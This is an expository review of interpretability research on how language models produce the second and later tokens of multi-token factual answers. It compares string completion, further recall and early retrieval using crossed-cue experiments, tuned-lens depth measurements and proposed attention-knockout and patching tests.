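| Kind of answer | First token | Rest after one question | Rest after another | Status |
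|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragment | "Leon" | "ardo" (painter of the *Mona Lisa*) | "ardo" (male lead in *Titanic*) | Illustration |
| Personal name | " Adam" | " Smith" | " Levine" | Illustration |
| Place name | " New" | " York" | " Delhi" | Illustration |
| Title | "The" | " Great Gatsby" | " Old Man and the Sea" | Illustration |
| Date | " October" | " 2, 1996" | another day and year | Measured on invented people |
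| Number | "1" | "18" (chemical elements) | "00" (boiling point of water in °C) | Illustration |

Even a word fragment can have more possible completions than it seems to. "Leon" could also begin "Leonard", unless the tokenizer has a separate token for that name. Among place names, " Los" leaves little besides " Angeles", while " San" begins dozens of cities. Titles that start with "The" are the extreme case, since the first token gives almost no information about the rest.

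*Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) describes a language model with an added memory of its training text. When the memory failed to retrieve the first name of someone in a news article, such as Elizabeth Warren, it usually retrieved the surname once the first name was in the context. The paper presents this as a cherry-picked example. The example also doesn't show that "Elizabeth" was enough, because the rest of the article helps the model choose Warren over Elizabeth Taylor.

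### Dates whose first token says little about the rest

Invented facts make the test much cleaner, because the researcher controls how much each token reveals about the next. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They picked each birth date at random from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, independently of the name and most other details. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the month, day and year as one token each.

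A full date contains about 16 bits of information, and the month accounts for only 3.6 of them. After the model writes " October", 5,600 dates are still possible, and nothing in the string makes any of them more likely than the others.

After this training, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had seen without any questions. According to the conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, the accuracy on full birth dates was 100%. The model must therefore have used the person's name for the later tokens too. Its greedy continuation accuracy would also be 100%, so a model can score perfectly on that measure even when the first token determines almost nothing about the rest of the answer.

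Accuracy fell sharply, to 20%, when the question asked only for the birth year, even though fine-tuning had included such questions. This is well above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but most of the time the models could give the year only after writing the month and day. The month and day don't determine the year in this data, but the models seem to have stored the year under the name, month and day together.

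Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern with employers. Each company in the data has one city, and in one version of the biographies the company always came before the city. The model trained on that version got 98% right when asked for the company and then the city, but only 5% when asked for them in the opposite order. When they shuffled the sentences of each biography, so that the city sometimes came first, accuracy was nearly perfect in both orders, so the order of the training text causes the problem. Shuffling sentences cannot help with birth years, because the month and day come before the year inside every date.

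These two cases differ in whether the model needs the person's name to produce the later tokens. After "Meta Platforms", it can write "Menlo Park" without using the name, which would be a kind of string completion, but it can't get the year after "October 2" without the name.

The birth-year result is hard to reconcile with early retrieval. If the model had retrieved the whole date before writing "October", it should have been able to give the year alone. But fine-tuning may have failed to train the model to output a year it had already retrieved, so the result supports further recall without proving it. Allen-Zhu and Li also note that the Llama and Mistral tokenizers they used split a year into four tokens, which explains some of the differences in accuracy between their models.

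It is also unclear how far this carries over to real names. Ordinary text often uses a surname alone ("Smith argued that..."), so a model is often trained to produce " Smith" without " Adam" before it. Fixed phrases are probably closer to the invented dates, because their parts rarely appear in another order. GPT-4 supplied the last character of common four-character Chinese idioms 91% of the time when given the other three, but the first character only 18% of the time. Completing an idiom doesn't require recalling a fact about the world, so this is a nearly pure case of left-to-right string completion.

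### Swapping first tokens between questions

Sok and colleagues ran the largest test on real questions, a crossed-cue control on four models. It swaps the first answer tokens of two questions rather than looking for two answers that begin alike. Suppose the answer to one question is Adam Smith and the answer to another is David Ricardo. The model answers each question twice, once starting with " Adam" and once with " David", so each token is the correct start for one question and an incorrect start for the other.

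The pairing rules are fairly strict:

- Both questions come from the same dataset and ask for the same one of seven broad types of answer.
- Neither token can begin an accepted answer to the other question.
- Neither gold first token was among the model's own candidates, meaning the most probable first tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

The main results also use only questions where the correct and the incorrect start had similar probabilities beforehand, within a factor of about 2.7.

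The correct start changed the model's original answer on 60% to 83% of questions, and the incorrect start did so on 63% to 89%. These rates are too similar to be informative, so Sok and colleagues compared how confident the model was in each continuation, measured by the average entropy of its tokens.

String completion alone would give 50% in this comparison. If " Adam" leads to " Smith" with great confidence whatever the question, it beats " David" on both questions, and it is the correct start for only one of them. The results were all higher. The last three columns give exact-match accuracy:

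| Model | Questions | More confident after the correct start | No token supplied | Start chosen by confidence | Correct start supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

The question therefore affects the later tokens even when the model gave little probability to the correct start. But the effect is moderate. We would see a 65% preference if the model always favoured the correct start on 30% of the questions and had a 50% chance of favouring it on the other 70%.

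The preference is much stronger where the model goes on to answer correctly. An incorrect start almost never led to a correct answer, so dividing the last two columns gives the share of correct completions in which choosing by confidence also gave the right start. This share is 75% to 84%, depending on the model. The same figures imply a preference of only 52% to 59% on the remaining questions. But this split brings back the problem that the swap was meant to solve, because tokens like "Leon" have confident continuations after any question and also tend to produce correct answers to their own questions. This raises the first range and lowers the second.

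The preference also varies with the type of answer. Sok and colleagues measured this for Llama-3.1 8B by adding up the two comparisons in each pair, which gave 72% overall. Dates were lowest, at 64%, and works such as books and films were highest, at 81%. This may be because an unlikely date looks much like a likely one, while a made-up film title is easy to tell from a real one. Pairing by narrower types gave 69% overall, and the difference from 72% is within the noise.

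### Does greater confidence amount to recall?

Sok and colleagues say the models recognise correct starts that they fail to produce. But confidence can also come from weaker sources than recall. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The answer may come from recall of Lindgren's birthplace, or from a heuristic that people with Swedish-sounding names were born in Sweden. They distinguish exact recall from heuristics like this one, guesswork and generic language modelling, and find that different MLP layers matter for recall than for heuristics and guesswork.

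The same ambiguity applies after a first token. If the question is about a Polish chemist, the model may be more confident in a Polish surname than an Irish one without knowing who the chemist was. Comparing first tokens with similar prior probabilities removes some of this ambiguity, because a token that suited the nationality would usually have been more probable to begin with. It can't remove all of it, because a short first token such as "K" reveals little about nationality, so the heuristic may only affect later tokens.

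The model usually isn't more confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one, though we might also expect it to be if the correct start triggered full recall. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 letters and digits in turn, using the most probable token that began with that character. On questions where the model had originally begun with the wrong character, the continuation from the correct one had lower entropy than the median of the other 35 in 83% of cases. It had lower entropy than the continuation from the model's own wrong start in only 40%.

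This also makes the recognition hard to use. For 64% of all questions, at least one of the 36 continuations was correct, but choosing the most probable full answer raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, reached 53.0%.

Recall varies in strength, so a stronger association with a wrong answer could override a model's weak memory of the right one. The crossed-cue results fit this explanation, but they fit almost as well with the model having a good sense of what sounds right. A swap between closely matched answers, such as Keynes and Mill, would better distinguish these explanations.

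### Does the first token only narrow the options?

A first token gives information even to someone who doesn't know the fact. Sok and colleagues point out that a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. They ran three other analyses on two Llama models to see how much of the benefit comes from narrowing the options this way.

The simplest control was to supply the most probable first token other than the gold one, which is usually a sensible but wrong start. On TriviaQA, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B from 66% to 52%, while the gold token raised it to 86% on the same questions. Across both models and all three English datasets, accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. Committing the model to just any plausible start therefore doesn't help. The control does little to show whether the model is guessing, though, because someone guessing from the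 first letters would also do worse with the wrong letters.

Accuracy stays surprisingly high after a wrong first token. Llama-3.1 70B lost only 12 points on TriviaQA, compared with 50 points after a random token, although the two tests used somewhat different questions. Some of the "wrong" tokens probably begin another accepted name, since only the first token of the main gold answer counted as correct. In other cases the model would have chosen the same token anyway, so supplying it changed nothing.

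Another possibility is that the gold token only selects among candidate answers the model already had. To test this, Sok and colleagues had the model complete each of its own candidate first tokens and counted a question as solved if any completion was correct. They call this an oracle because identifying the correct completion requires the gold answer. The table splits the original errors by whether any of the candidates could lead into the gold first token.

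| Model | Correct start among the candidates | Share of errors | Corrected by the gold token | Corrected by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Yes | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

The oracle can correct errors in the "No" rows through other accepted names, such as "Mark Twain" for Samuel Clemens. When the correct start was among the candidates, the oracle did better than the gold token, so choosing between options could explain the gold token's benefit there. When the correct start was missing, the gold token corrected many more errors than the oracle, so it must have provided something that none of the model's own starts did. That could equally be access to a stored fact or a useful hint.

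Even when the model had only one candidate, and so no choice to make, the gold token beat the oracle by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. But unlike the table, this comparison includes one-token answers, where the supplied token is the whole answer, so part of the advantage is trivial.

The third analysis asks whether the benefit is greatest when the first token gives the answer away. For questions where the correct start was not among the candidates, Sok and colleagues grouped the results by how many gold answers in the dataset share the first token. The figures show by how many points the gold token beat the oracle:

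| Gold answers that share the first token | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 2 to 5 | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| 6 to 20 | 15.3 | 10.3 |
| 21 or more | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The first few letters of an answer help the model less when they are unique to that answer than when 2 to 20 answers share them. If the model only worked out the answer from those letters, unique ones should help most. Shared letters leave several possible answers, which the question can help narrow down. Sok and colleagues take the greater benefit from shared letters as a sign of recall.

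The bottom row is harder to reconcile with that view. Their explanation, that such common starts carry almost no information, is exaggerated. In a dataset with 3,000 different answers, a token shared by 30 of them still rules out 99% of the answers. If a model had the fact stored and only needed help starting the answer, a common first name like " John" should often be enough. The near-zero advantage suggests that the token helps only when it narrows the options quite far.

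The low figure for unique starts may also have an explanation that doesn't involve recall. Unusual first tokens may belong to obscure answers, which the model is less likely to know or guess. Comparing questions of equal difficulty would help, as would counting competing answers from outside the dataset. Together, the three analyses rule out the idea that any plausible start is enough and make it unlikely that the letters alone explain the results. The model could still be making an informed guess from the letters and the topic of the question.

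### Errors that sampled reasoning also solves

Sampled reasoning can show whether a model reaches the answer without being given the first token. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 reasoning attempts per question. For the 8B Llama model, at least one attempt was correct for 77% of the errors that the gold first token corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The overlap is larger than chance would produce, so the model can reach the answer to many of these questions by itself.

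Sok and colleagues treat a solved question as a sign that the fact is encoded in the model, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. The earlier study's approach is slightly different, because its Wikipedia completion test allows no reasoning, since a model that reasons can also reach the answer through inference or an educated guess.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. If half of a model's errors concerned encoded facts, a successful recovery would raise the chance that the fact was encoded from 50% to somewhere between 67% and 93%.

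The newer study's criterion is also much looser, requiring only one correct answer in 16 attempts. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if most of the gradable answers to each of four differently worded questions were right. A model that guesses correctly 10% of the time would meet the newer criterion on 81% of questions, if its attempts were independent.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain all the successes with reasoning, because 16 direct answers without reasoning should produce many too. In the Gemma models, 16 direct attempts solved far fewer questions than supplying the gold first token did, while 16 attempts with reasoning solved slightly more than the gold token did in all but the smallest model. Reasoning might still produce better guesses, for instance by listing the economists of the period before choosing one. Running the completion test on the errors that supplying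 the first token corrects would show more directly how many of those facts the model had stored.

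## How many layers each answer token needs

How early " Smith" appears in a model's layers may depend on whether the model predicts it from " Adam" alone or also uses the question. Completing a familiar name could take a single layer. Using the question may take more layers because, according to Geva and colleagues, attention extracts the answer mostly in the upper layers. Researchers can look for this difference by reading out a prediction at every layer.

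### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

After the last layer, a model normalises the state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives one logit per token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the state x after an earlier layer ℓ, as if the model ended there:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(x^{\ell})$$

The logit lens requires no training, but it assumes that early layers represent predictions in the same way as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. In two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. If this happened at the " Adam" position, it would return " Adam" rather than a candidate surname.

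Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a linear map and adds a constant:

$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

Training adjusts A and b separately for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's own final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the lens relies on the same information as the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions in the state that most affected the lens tended to be the ones that most affected the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

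A common measure of depth is the earliest layer at which the model's final prediction ranks first. If " Smith" ranks first at layer 3, drops back, and ranks first again from layer 20 to the end, this measure gives 3. Prediction depth, as Belrose and colleagues call it, is the layer after which the top token stops changing, which here is 20. Late changes are common. In six newer models, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) finds that between 33% and 85% of tokens settle only in the last quarter of the layers.

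Strictly speaking, neither measure shows how many layers a token needs. The model runs every layer for every token, and a token that ranks first at an early layer may depend on later layers to stay first.

### Later answer tokens emerge earlier

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) applied the tuned lens to facts from MQuAKE, a knowledge-editing dataset. A typical prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is located in", with the answer "New York City". The study tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on answers of one to three tokens and counted only correct predictions.

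For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The trend was similar in the other models. In ordinary text, words such as "the" emerged at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives emerged closer to layer 20.

The first token of a longer answer also emerged later than a single-token answer. It emerged around layer 25 in both Pythia and Llama 3, while single-token answers emerged at layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may need to anticipate the later tokens before choosing the first. A simpler explanation is that the single-token answers may just be better known, since tokenizers tend to keep common names whole.

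To check whether easier tokens finish earlier, they also counted how often the top token at each layer already matched the model's final choice. The top token is what the model would write if it stopped at that layer, which is called early exit. The match rate gives the share of tokens that match at each layer, which an average layer number doesn't show. But it comes from the same tuned lens, so it can't reveal errors in the lens.

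### Different questions at each position

The averages for the first, second and third tokens may describe largely different questions. These are the numbers of prompts behind them:

| Model | Two-token answers: first | Second | Three-token answers: first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 285 | 2,190 | 98 | 480 | 631 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 353 | 2,085 | 409 | 846 | 924 |
| Llama 2 7B | 820 | 2,260 | 320 | 710 | 690 |
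| Llama 3 8B | 1,086 | 2,378 | 353 | 756 | 724 |

The paper does not state how earlier tokens were supplied for the main results. The study most likely used teacher forcing and kept each correct prediction separately, including second tokens after a first token that the model would have got wrong. If the models had written each answer themselves and the study had kept only fully correct answers, the counts for answers of the same length would be equal. An appendix describes letting the model write as many tokens as the gold answer has, but the counts don't fit that description.

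At most 13% of the second-token prompts for GPT-2 XL, and 46% for Llama 3 8B, can also be in the first-token average. This difference in prompts could by itself produce the drop in depth. For example, GPT-2 XL might get both tokens right on 285 questions, with both emerging at layer 25, and only the second token right on the other 1,905, with that token emerging at layer 10. The averages would then be layer 25 for first tokens and layer 12 for second tokens, even though no answer's second token emerged before its first.

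The extra questions probably favour easy completions. A model that gets the first token wrong may still predict " York" after " New". A fairer comparison would use only questions where the model gets every token right and average the difference in depth within each answer.

For wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues let the models write freely and had Gemini 2.5 mark where each answer ended, so every position in the comparison should come from the same set of answers. In all four models, the second token of two-token answers still emerged at an earlier layer than the first, and so did the third token of three-token answers. The drop in layers is therefore probably real, but it doesn't depend on recalling the correct fact.

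When the model answered wrongly, the first token of a multi-token answer did not emerge later than a single-token answer, as it had with correct answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling an incorrect fact takes less computation. The result also counts against their idea that the first token emerges later because the model must anticipate the rest, since the model would have to anticipate just as many tokens in a wrong three-token answer as in a correct one.

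Averages can also hide differences between tokens. If half of the third tokens emerged at layer 4 and half at layer 20, the average would be layer 12, where none of them emerged. Some third tokens could simply complete the string that the earlier tokens began, while others could depend on the question.

### What the lens can find in the first token alone

The tuned lens may show a second token before the model has computed it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tested how well a linear map can predict the next token from the current token's embedding, before any layer has run. In Pythia 1B, the map's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with bigram predictions, which use only the current token. The tuned lens also uses a linear map, so it could turn the embedding of " Adam" into " Smith" by itself.

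This problem mostly affects later answer tokens. The last token of the prompt, such as " in" or a colon, gives almost no information about the first answer token, while " Adam" gives a lot about the second. The lens can therefore find the second token more easily, even if the model treats both in the same way. Applying a trained lens directly to the embeddings would show how many second tokens it can find from the embeddings alone. The effect may vary between models, because the same correlation was only 0.62 in Pythia 160M.

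Token frequency may also explain part of the drop, since Gupta and colleagues didn't match first and later answer tokens by frequency. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens are among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. A common token inside an answer, such as " of" in "Bank of England", could therefore rank first early just because it is common. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens so that "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on training, it still appeared very often as an early prediction. The preference for common tokens is thus probably not just a product of how they trained the lens.

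The choice of lens can even reverse the order in which kinds of words emerge. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, also recorded the earliest layer at which the top token matched the final one, but without a trained map. In German-to-English translation, determiners such as "the" emerged at layer 25.7 on average and nouns at layer 19.8, the reverse of the order Gupta and colleagues found. The texts also differ, but the lens is a likely cause. In one example from *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), three methods of reading the same model first find its final token at layers 16, 20 and 24.

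The drop in depth after the first token may be more robust than these layer numbers. Shan and colleagues found that, in several languages, the beginnings of words tend to need more layers than the remaining pieces. They studied translation, so the drop in depth, like the drop in entropy, is not specific to factual recall.

### Memorised endings

If string completion always finished in the first few layers, a second token that emerged only in later layers would be evidence that the model had used the question. Idioms are a good test of whether it does finish that early, because completing them is nearly pure string completion. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms and had models predict the last word, such as "molehill" after "make a mountain out of a". They excluded idioms whose ending most of their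 test models could predict from a fragment of the phrase.

GPT-2 large completed 392 of them correctly. With an untuned readout like the logit lens, the memorised word rose to near the top rank by about layer 20 of 36, but its probability stayed below 10%. In the remaining layers, its probability rose above 60%. Haviv and colleagues call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting.

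They also removed most of the MLP output from up to three consecutive layers of GPT-2 medium. Doing this in the earliest layers often changed the predicted word, but the effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and removals in the upper layers rarely changed the word. The experiment supports the two phases without relying on the readout.

In GPT-2 large, memorised endings started at about 3,000th, compared with about 1,500th for other predictions. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers promote common two-word sequences, while an idiom's ending depends on the whole phrase. Memorised facts behaved similarly, coming near the top of the ranking at layer 16 of 24 in GPT-2 medium.

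String completion can therefore take more than half of the layers. At the other extreme, *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a 12-layer model in which " Lincoln" after "Abraham" ranks first from the first layer. Second tokens in Pythia-6.9B, at layer 20 of 32, fall well between these extremes. Comparing exact depths would still be misleading, because Haviv and colleagues averaged ranks rather than layers. The average rank is still about 100 when 90 of 100 endings already rank first and the other ten rank about 1,000th.

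*Guess or Recall?* (2025) also finds more than one pattern in memorised text. It associates text that is easy to guess with connections between tokens in low layers, and text that the model must recall with connections in the highest layers.

A model may need some layers just to combine several tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measured how many by swapping the model's states between pairs of words that differ in one token. Joining the tokens took about two layers for two-token words and six for six-token words, at most 19% of the network. A completion that depends on several earlier tokens probably needs at least a few layers, but a few is far fewer than the 12 for third tokens in Pythia-6.9B.

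### The same second token, with and without the question

The earlier emergence of later tokens fits string completion, but it also fits early retrieval if the model reads out the stored answer quickly. Gupta and colleagues mention such advance preparation as a partial explanation. However, each layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. If the model reads the second token at layer 20 from the position that predicted the first, that position must have contained the second token by layer 19, about eight layers before the first token became the top prediction. This is possible, because a state can contain a later token without the lens showing it. But if the averages for the two tokens describe the same answers, the model can't have retrieved the whole answer only at the layer where the first token emerged.

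Further recall for later tokens might also be quick. *Relation Before Entity* finds that information about the subject is available at the subject's position from the earliest layers, but starts to control the first prediction 10 to 16 tested layers after the relation does. The delay comes from moving the information to the final position, and nobody has shown that this takes as long for a second token.

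One could separate string completion from use of the question by comparing how many layers the same second token needs in two answers. The questions could be "Who was US secretary of state in 2010?" and "Who was US president in 1995?", which are similar in topic and form. " Clinton" is nearly certain after " Hillary" whatever the question, but after " Bill", " Gates" and " Murray" are also plausible. Before the comparison, changing each question while keeping the first answer token would confirm that " Clinton" depends on the question after " Bill" but hardly at all after " Hillary".

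The model should write both names itself, and the comparison should cover many such pairs. Token frequency could not explain a difference, because the second token is the same, and neither could a different set of questions at each position. If " Clinton" emerged several layers later after " Bill", the likely reason would be that the model had used the question. If it emerged equally early, depth would not show whether the model had used the question.

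The lens's head start would remain a problem, since the embedding of " Hillary" points to " Clinton" more strongly than that of " Bill" does. A causal test avoids this problem by running the model on the president question and on "Who founded Microsoft with Paul Allen?", with " Bill" supplied in both. The state at the " Bill" position is then copied from the Microsoft run into the president run, one layer at a time. Copying an early state should change little, because later layers can still use the original question. The layer from which the copy changes " Clinton" to " Gates" shows when information from the question has come to determine the second token. Early retrieval and further recall could both produce the same layer, so telling them apart would still require finding which earlier position the information came from.

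## What attention and MLP layers would contribute in each case

To find out where the model gets " Smith", researchers can examine the attention heads and MLPs at the " Adam" position. Direct logit attribution splits a token's score among these components, attention knockout tests which earlier positions the prediction depends on, and activation patching tests what information a component carries. These methods need few changes to work on the second answer token.

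### Splitting the score of the second token

The final state at the " Adam" position is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that attention and MLPs have added to it. The last normalisation divides this state by its overall size, σ, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Because σ depends on the whole state, the logit does not split neatly into one part per component. Yan and Jia, in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, solve this by computing σ once from the real final state and keeping it fixed. The amount that component c adds to the logit of token v is then

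$$\text{DLA}_c(v) = u_v \cdot \frac{g \odot z_c}{\sigma}$$

Here z_c is the component's output, g holds the learned weights and u_v is the row of W_U for token v. If the embedding counts as a component, the parts add up exactly to the logit. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a constant, which the same method can handle.)

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores the normalisation but splits attention further, by the position that each head reads. If head h gives position j the weight α, and y is what the head would write if it read only that position, then

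$$\text{DLA}_h(v) = \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\; u_v \cdot \frac{g \odot y_{h,j}}{\sigma}$$

At the " Adam" position, the "Nations" term is what the head adds directly to " Smith" by attending to the end of the book's title. The colon term is what it adds directly by attending to the position where the model predicted " Adam".

The logit of " Smith" alone is hard to interpret, because a component that favours surnames in general raises it too. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores the correct answer minus a wrong one, such as Virginia minus Milan for the location of Virginia State Route 33. For a later answer token, the two candidates should be continuations of the same first token:

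$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Smith}) - \text{logit}(\text{Levine})$$

Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so " Smith" is exactly e^D times as probable as " Levine".

Suppose D is 5 for the question about *The Wealth of Nations* and −3 for a question about the lead singer of Maroon 5, with " Adam" supplied in both. " Smith" is then about 150 times as probable as " Levine" after the first question, and " Levine" about 20 times as probable as " Smith" after the second. The contributions to D might look like this (the numbers are invented):

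| Component at the " Adam" position | *The Wealth of Nations* | Maroon 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of " Adam" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Early MLPs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Middle and late MLPs | 2.5 | −4.0 | 6.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | −3.0 | 8.0 |

If the two questions have the same number of tokens, the " Adam" position starts from the same vector in both runs. Anything the model computes from that vector alone contributes about equally to both totals, so it mostly cancels out in the last column. The whole column would be close to zero under pure string completion.

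Attention matters more than its 1.5 of the 8 points in the table might suggest. MLPs can't read other positions, so every difference between the two runs must have reached the " Adam" position through attention. Direct logit attribution credits the component that directly raises " Smith", even if another component brought the information it needed.

### Blocking attention and copying activations

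Attention knockout tests this dependence on earlier positions. At the second-token step, it works as follows:

1. Give the model the question and " Adam", and record D.
2. Choose some earlier positions, such as the title's, and a window of neighbouring layers.
3. In those layers, stop every head at the " Adam" position from reading the chosen positions.
4. Let the run continue and record D again.
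5. Repeat with other windows and other positions, including the colon.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, applied this method to the first answer token using windows of about 18% of the layers. Wide windows are useful because several neighbouring layers often contribute the same thing, so blocking only one may have little effect.

Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it, as in the test that copies states between two " Bill" questions. Here the researcher copies the output of one component at one position from the Maroon 5 run into the other run. The effect is the share of the gap in D that the copy closes:

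$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

The Maroon 5 run is the source. A copy that lowers D from 5 to 1 has an effect of 0.5, because 1 is halfway from 5 to −3.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes scoring each output token separately from scoring the whole sequence together. Separate scores are better here because a joint score would mix effects on " Smith" with effects on " Adam".

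Both methods can miss a component that has a backup. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies sentences that GPT-2 small completes by repeating one of two names. When the researchers knocked out the heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over. The model also still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first layer, but it failed when they knocked out all of them.

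*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar redundancy on a smaller scale. Six neurons in Llama-3.1 8B make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed most predictions substantially, but removing any one made almost no difference. A component may therefore contribute to predicting " Smith" even if blocking it alone leaves the prediction unchanged.

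### Predictions for the three cases

These are the results one would expect at the " Adam" position:

| Test | String completion | Further recall | Early retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where attention gets useful information | " Adam" itself | The subject and relation | The colon |
| MLPs that favour " Smith" | Mostly early | Middle and late | Few, though late MLPs may amplify it |
| Block " Adam" from reading the subject | No effect | D moves towards its value without the question | Little effect |
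| Block " Adam" from reading the colon | No effect | Little effect | D moves towards its value without the question |
| Copy the colon's late-layer state from the Maroon 5 run | No effect | Little effect | " Smith" becomes " Levine" |

For string completion, the model can predict the second token without attending to earlier positions, because it makes that prediction at the position of the first token, " Adam". Short-range attention matters from the third token on. To write " Keynes" after " John Maynard", for example, the model may need to read " John" from the " Maynard" position.

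The predictions for further recall assume that the model repeats the process Geva and colleagues describe for the first token. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, blocking the final position from reading the subject or relation hurt recall most in layers 10 to 20. The roles of attention and MLPs are less certain. Fierro and colleagues counted how often each component's output alone pointed to the model's answer. In two multilingual models, MLPs did this more often than attention in most languages, but attention did it more often in English. Further recall could therefore appear mainly as an MLP contribution, as in the invented table.

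Under early retrieval, attention in the later layers would copy the surname from the colon to " Adam". The MLPs at " Adam" would not need to look anything up, but they could still strengthen the surname.

### What early layers do with nearby tokens

The prediction that string completion relies on early MLPs has some direct support. Chang and Bergen searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to match such predictions with a correlation of 0.96. The first layer's MLP held the largest share of these parameters, which suggests that it could contribute much of the prediction of " Smith" from " Adam". However, the largest model in the study had only about a billion parameters.

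Shilov and colleagues found a more complex pattern in Llama-3.1 8B. Using ten million pieces of text, they identified groups of neurons that often matter together, and had a language model label what each group does. Neurons in groups that complete split words were most common in the first layer, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Groups labelled "retrieval and computation" peaked around layers 17 to 22. A group that supports the phrase "each other" uses neurons from layer 12 to layer 29.

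An MLP contribution from the middle layers is therefore only weak evidence of further recall. The labels don't establish where recall happens either, because "retrieval and computation" also includes arithmetic and copying from the text, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong.

Other studies show in more detail how early layers join word fragments that are already in the text. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* takes words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and splits them in two, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Both words end in the same fragment, so any difference at that position must come from the first fragment, through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output from a word that the model had joined well to one that it had joined badly closed 53% of the gap between them.

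When the words shared their first fragment instead, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output from the same layer closed 53%. Attention seems to send a signal about the earlier fragment, which the MLP then combines with the current one. In longer words, the middle positions pass the signal along.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, reached a compatible result from GPT-2's weights, without running the model. They calculated which tokens each first-layer head would attend to most strongly, ignoring position. When the current token is " Jackson", the top matches for one head include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

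These studies examine cases where both parts of the name are already in the input. A head that connects " Jackson" to " Michael" cannot help predict " Jackson", because it acts only once " Jackson" is in the text. It could help predict a third token by combining the first two into a name that an MLP can complete.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether early layers focus on recent tokens more generally. They cut ordinary texts down to the last few tokens and compared the resulting states with those from the full texts. When they kept five tokens, the states were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, and the similarity fell gradually over about the first ten layers. Even the earliest states did not match perfectly, so early layers also use some distant context. Word fragments depended especially little on distant text, while punctuation depended on it more.

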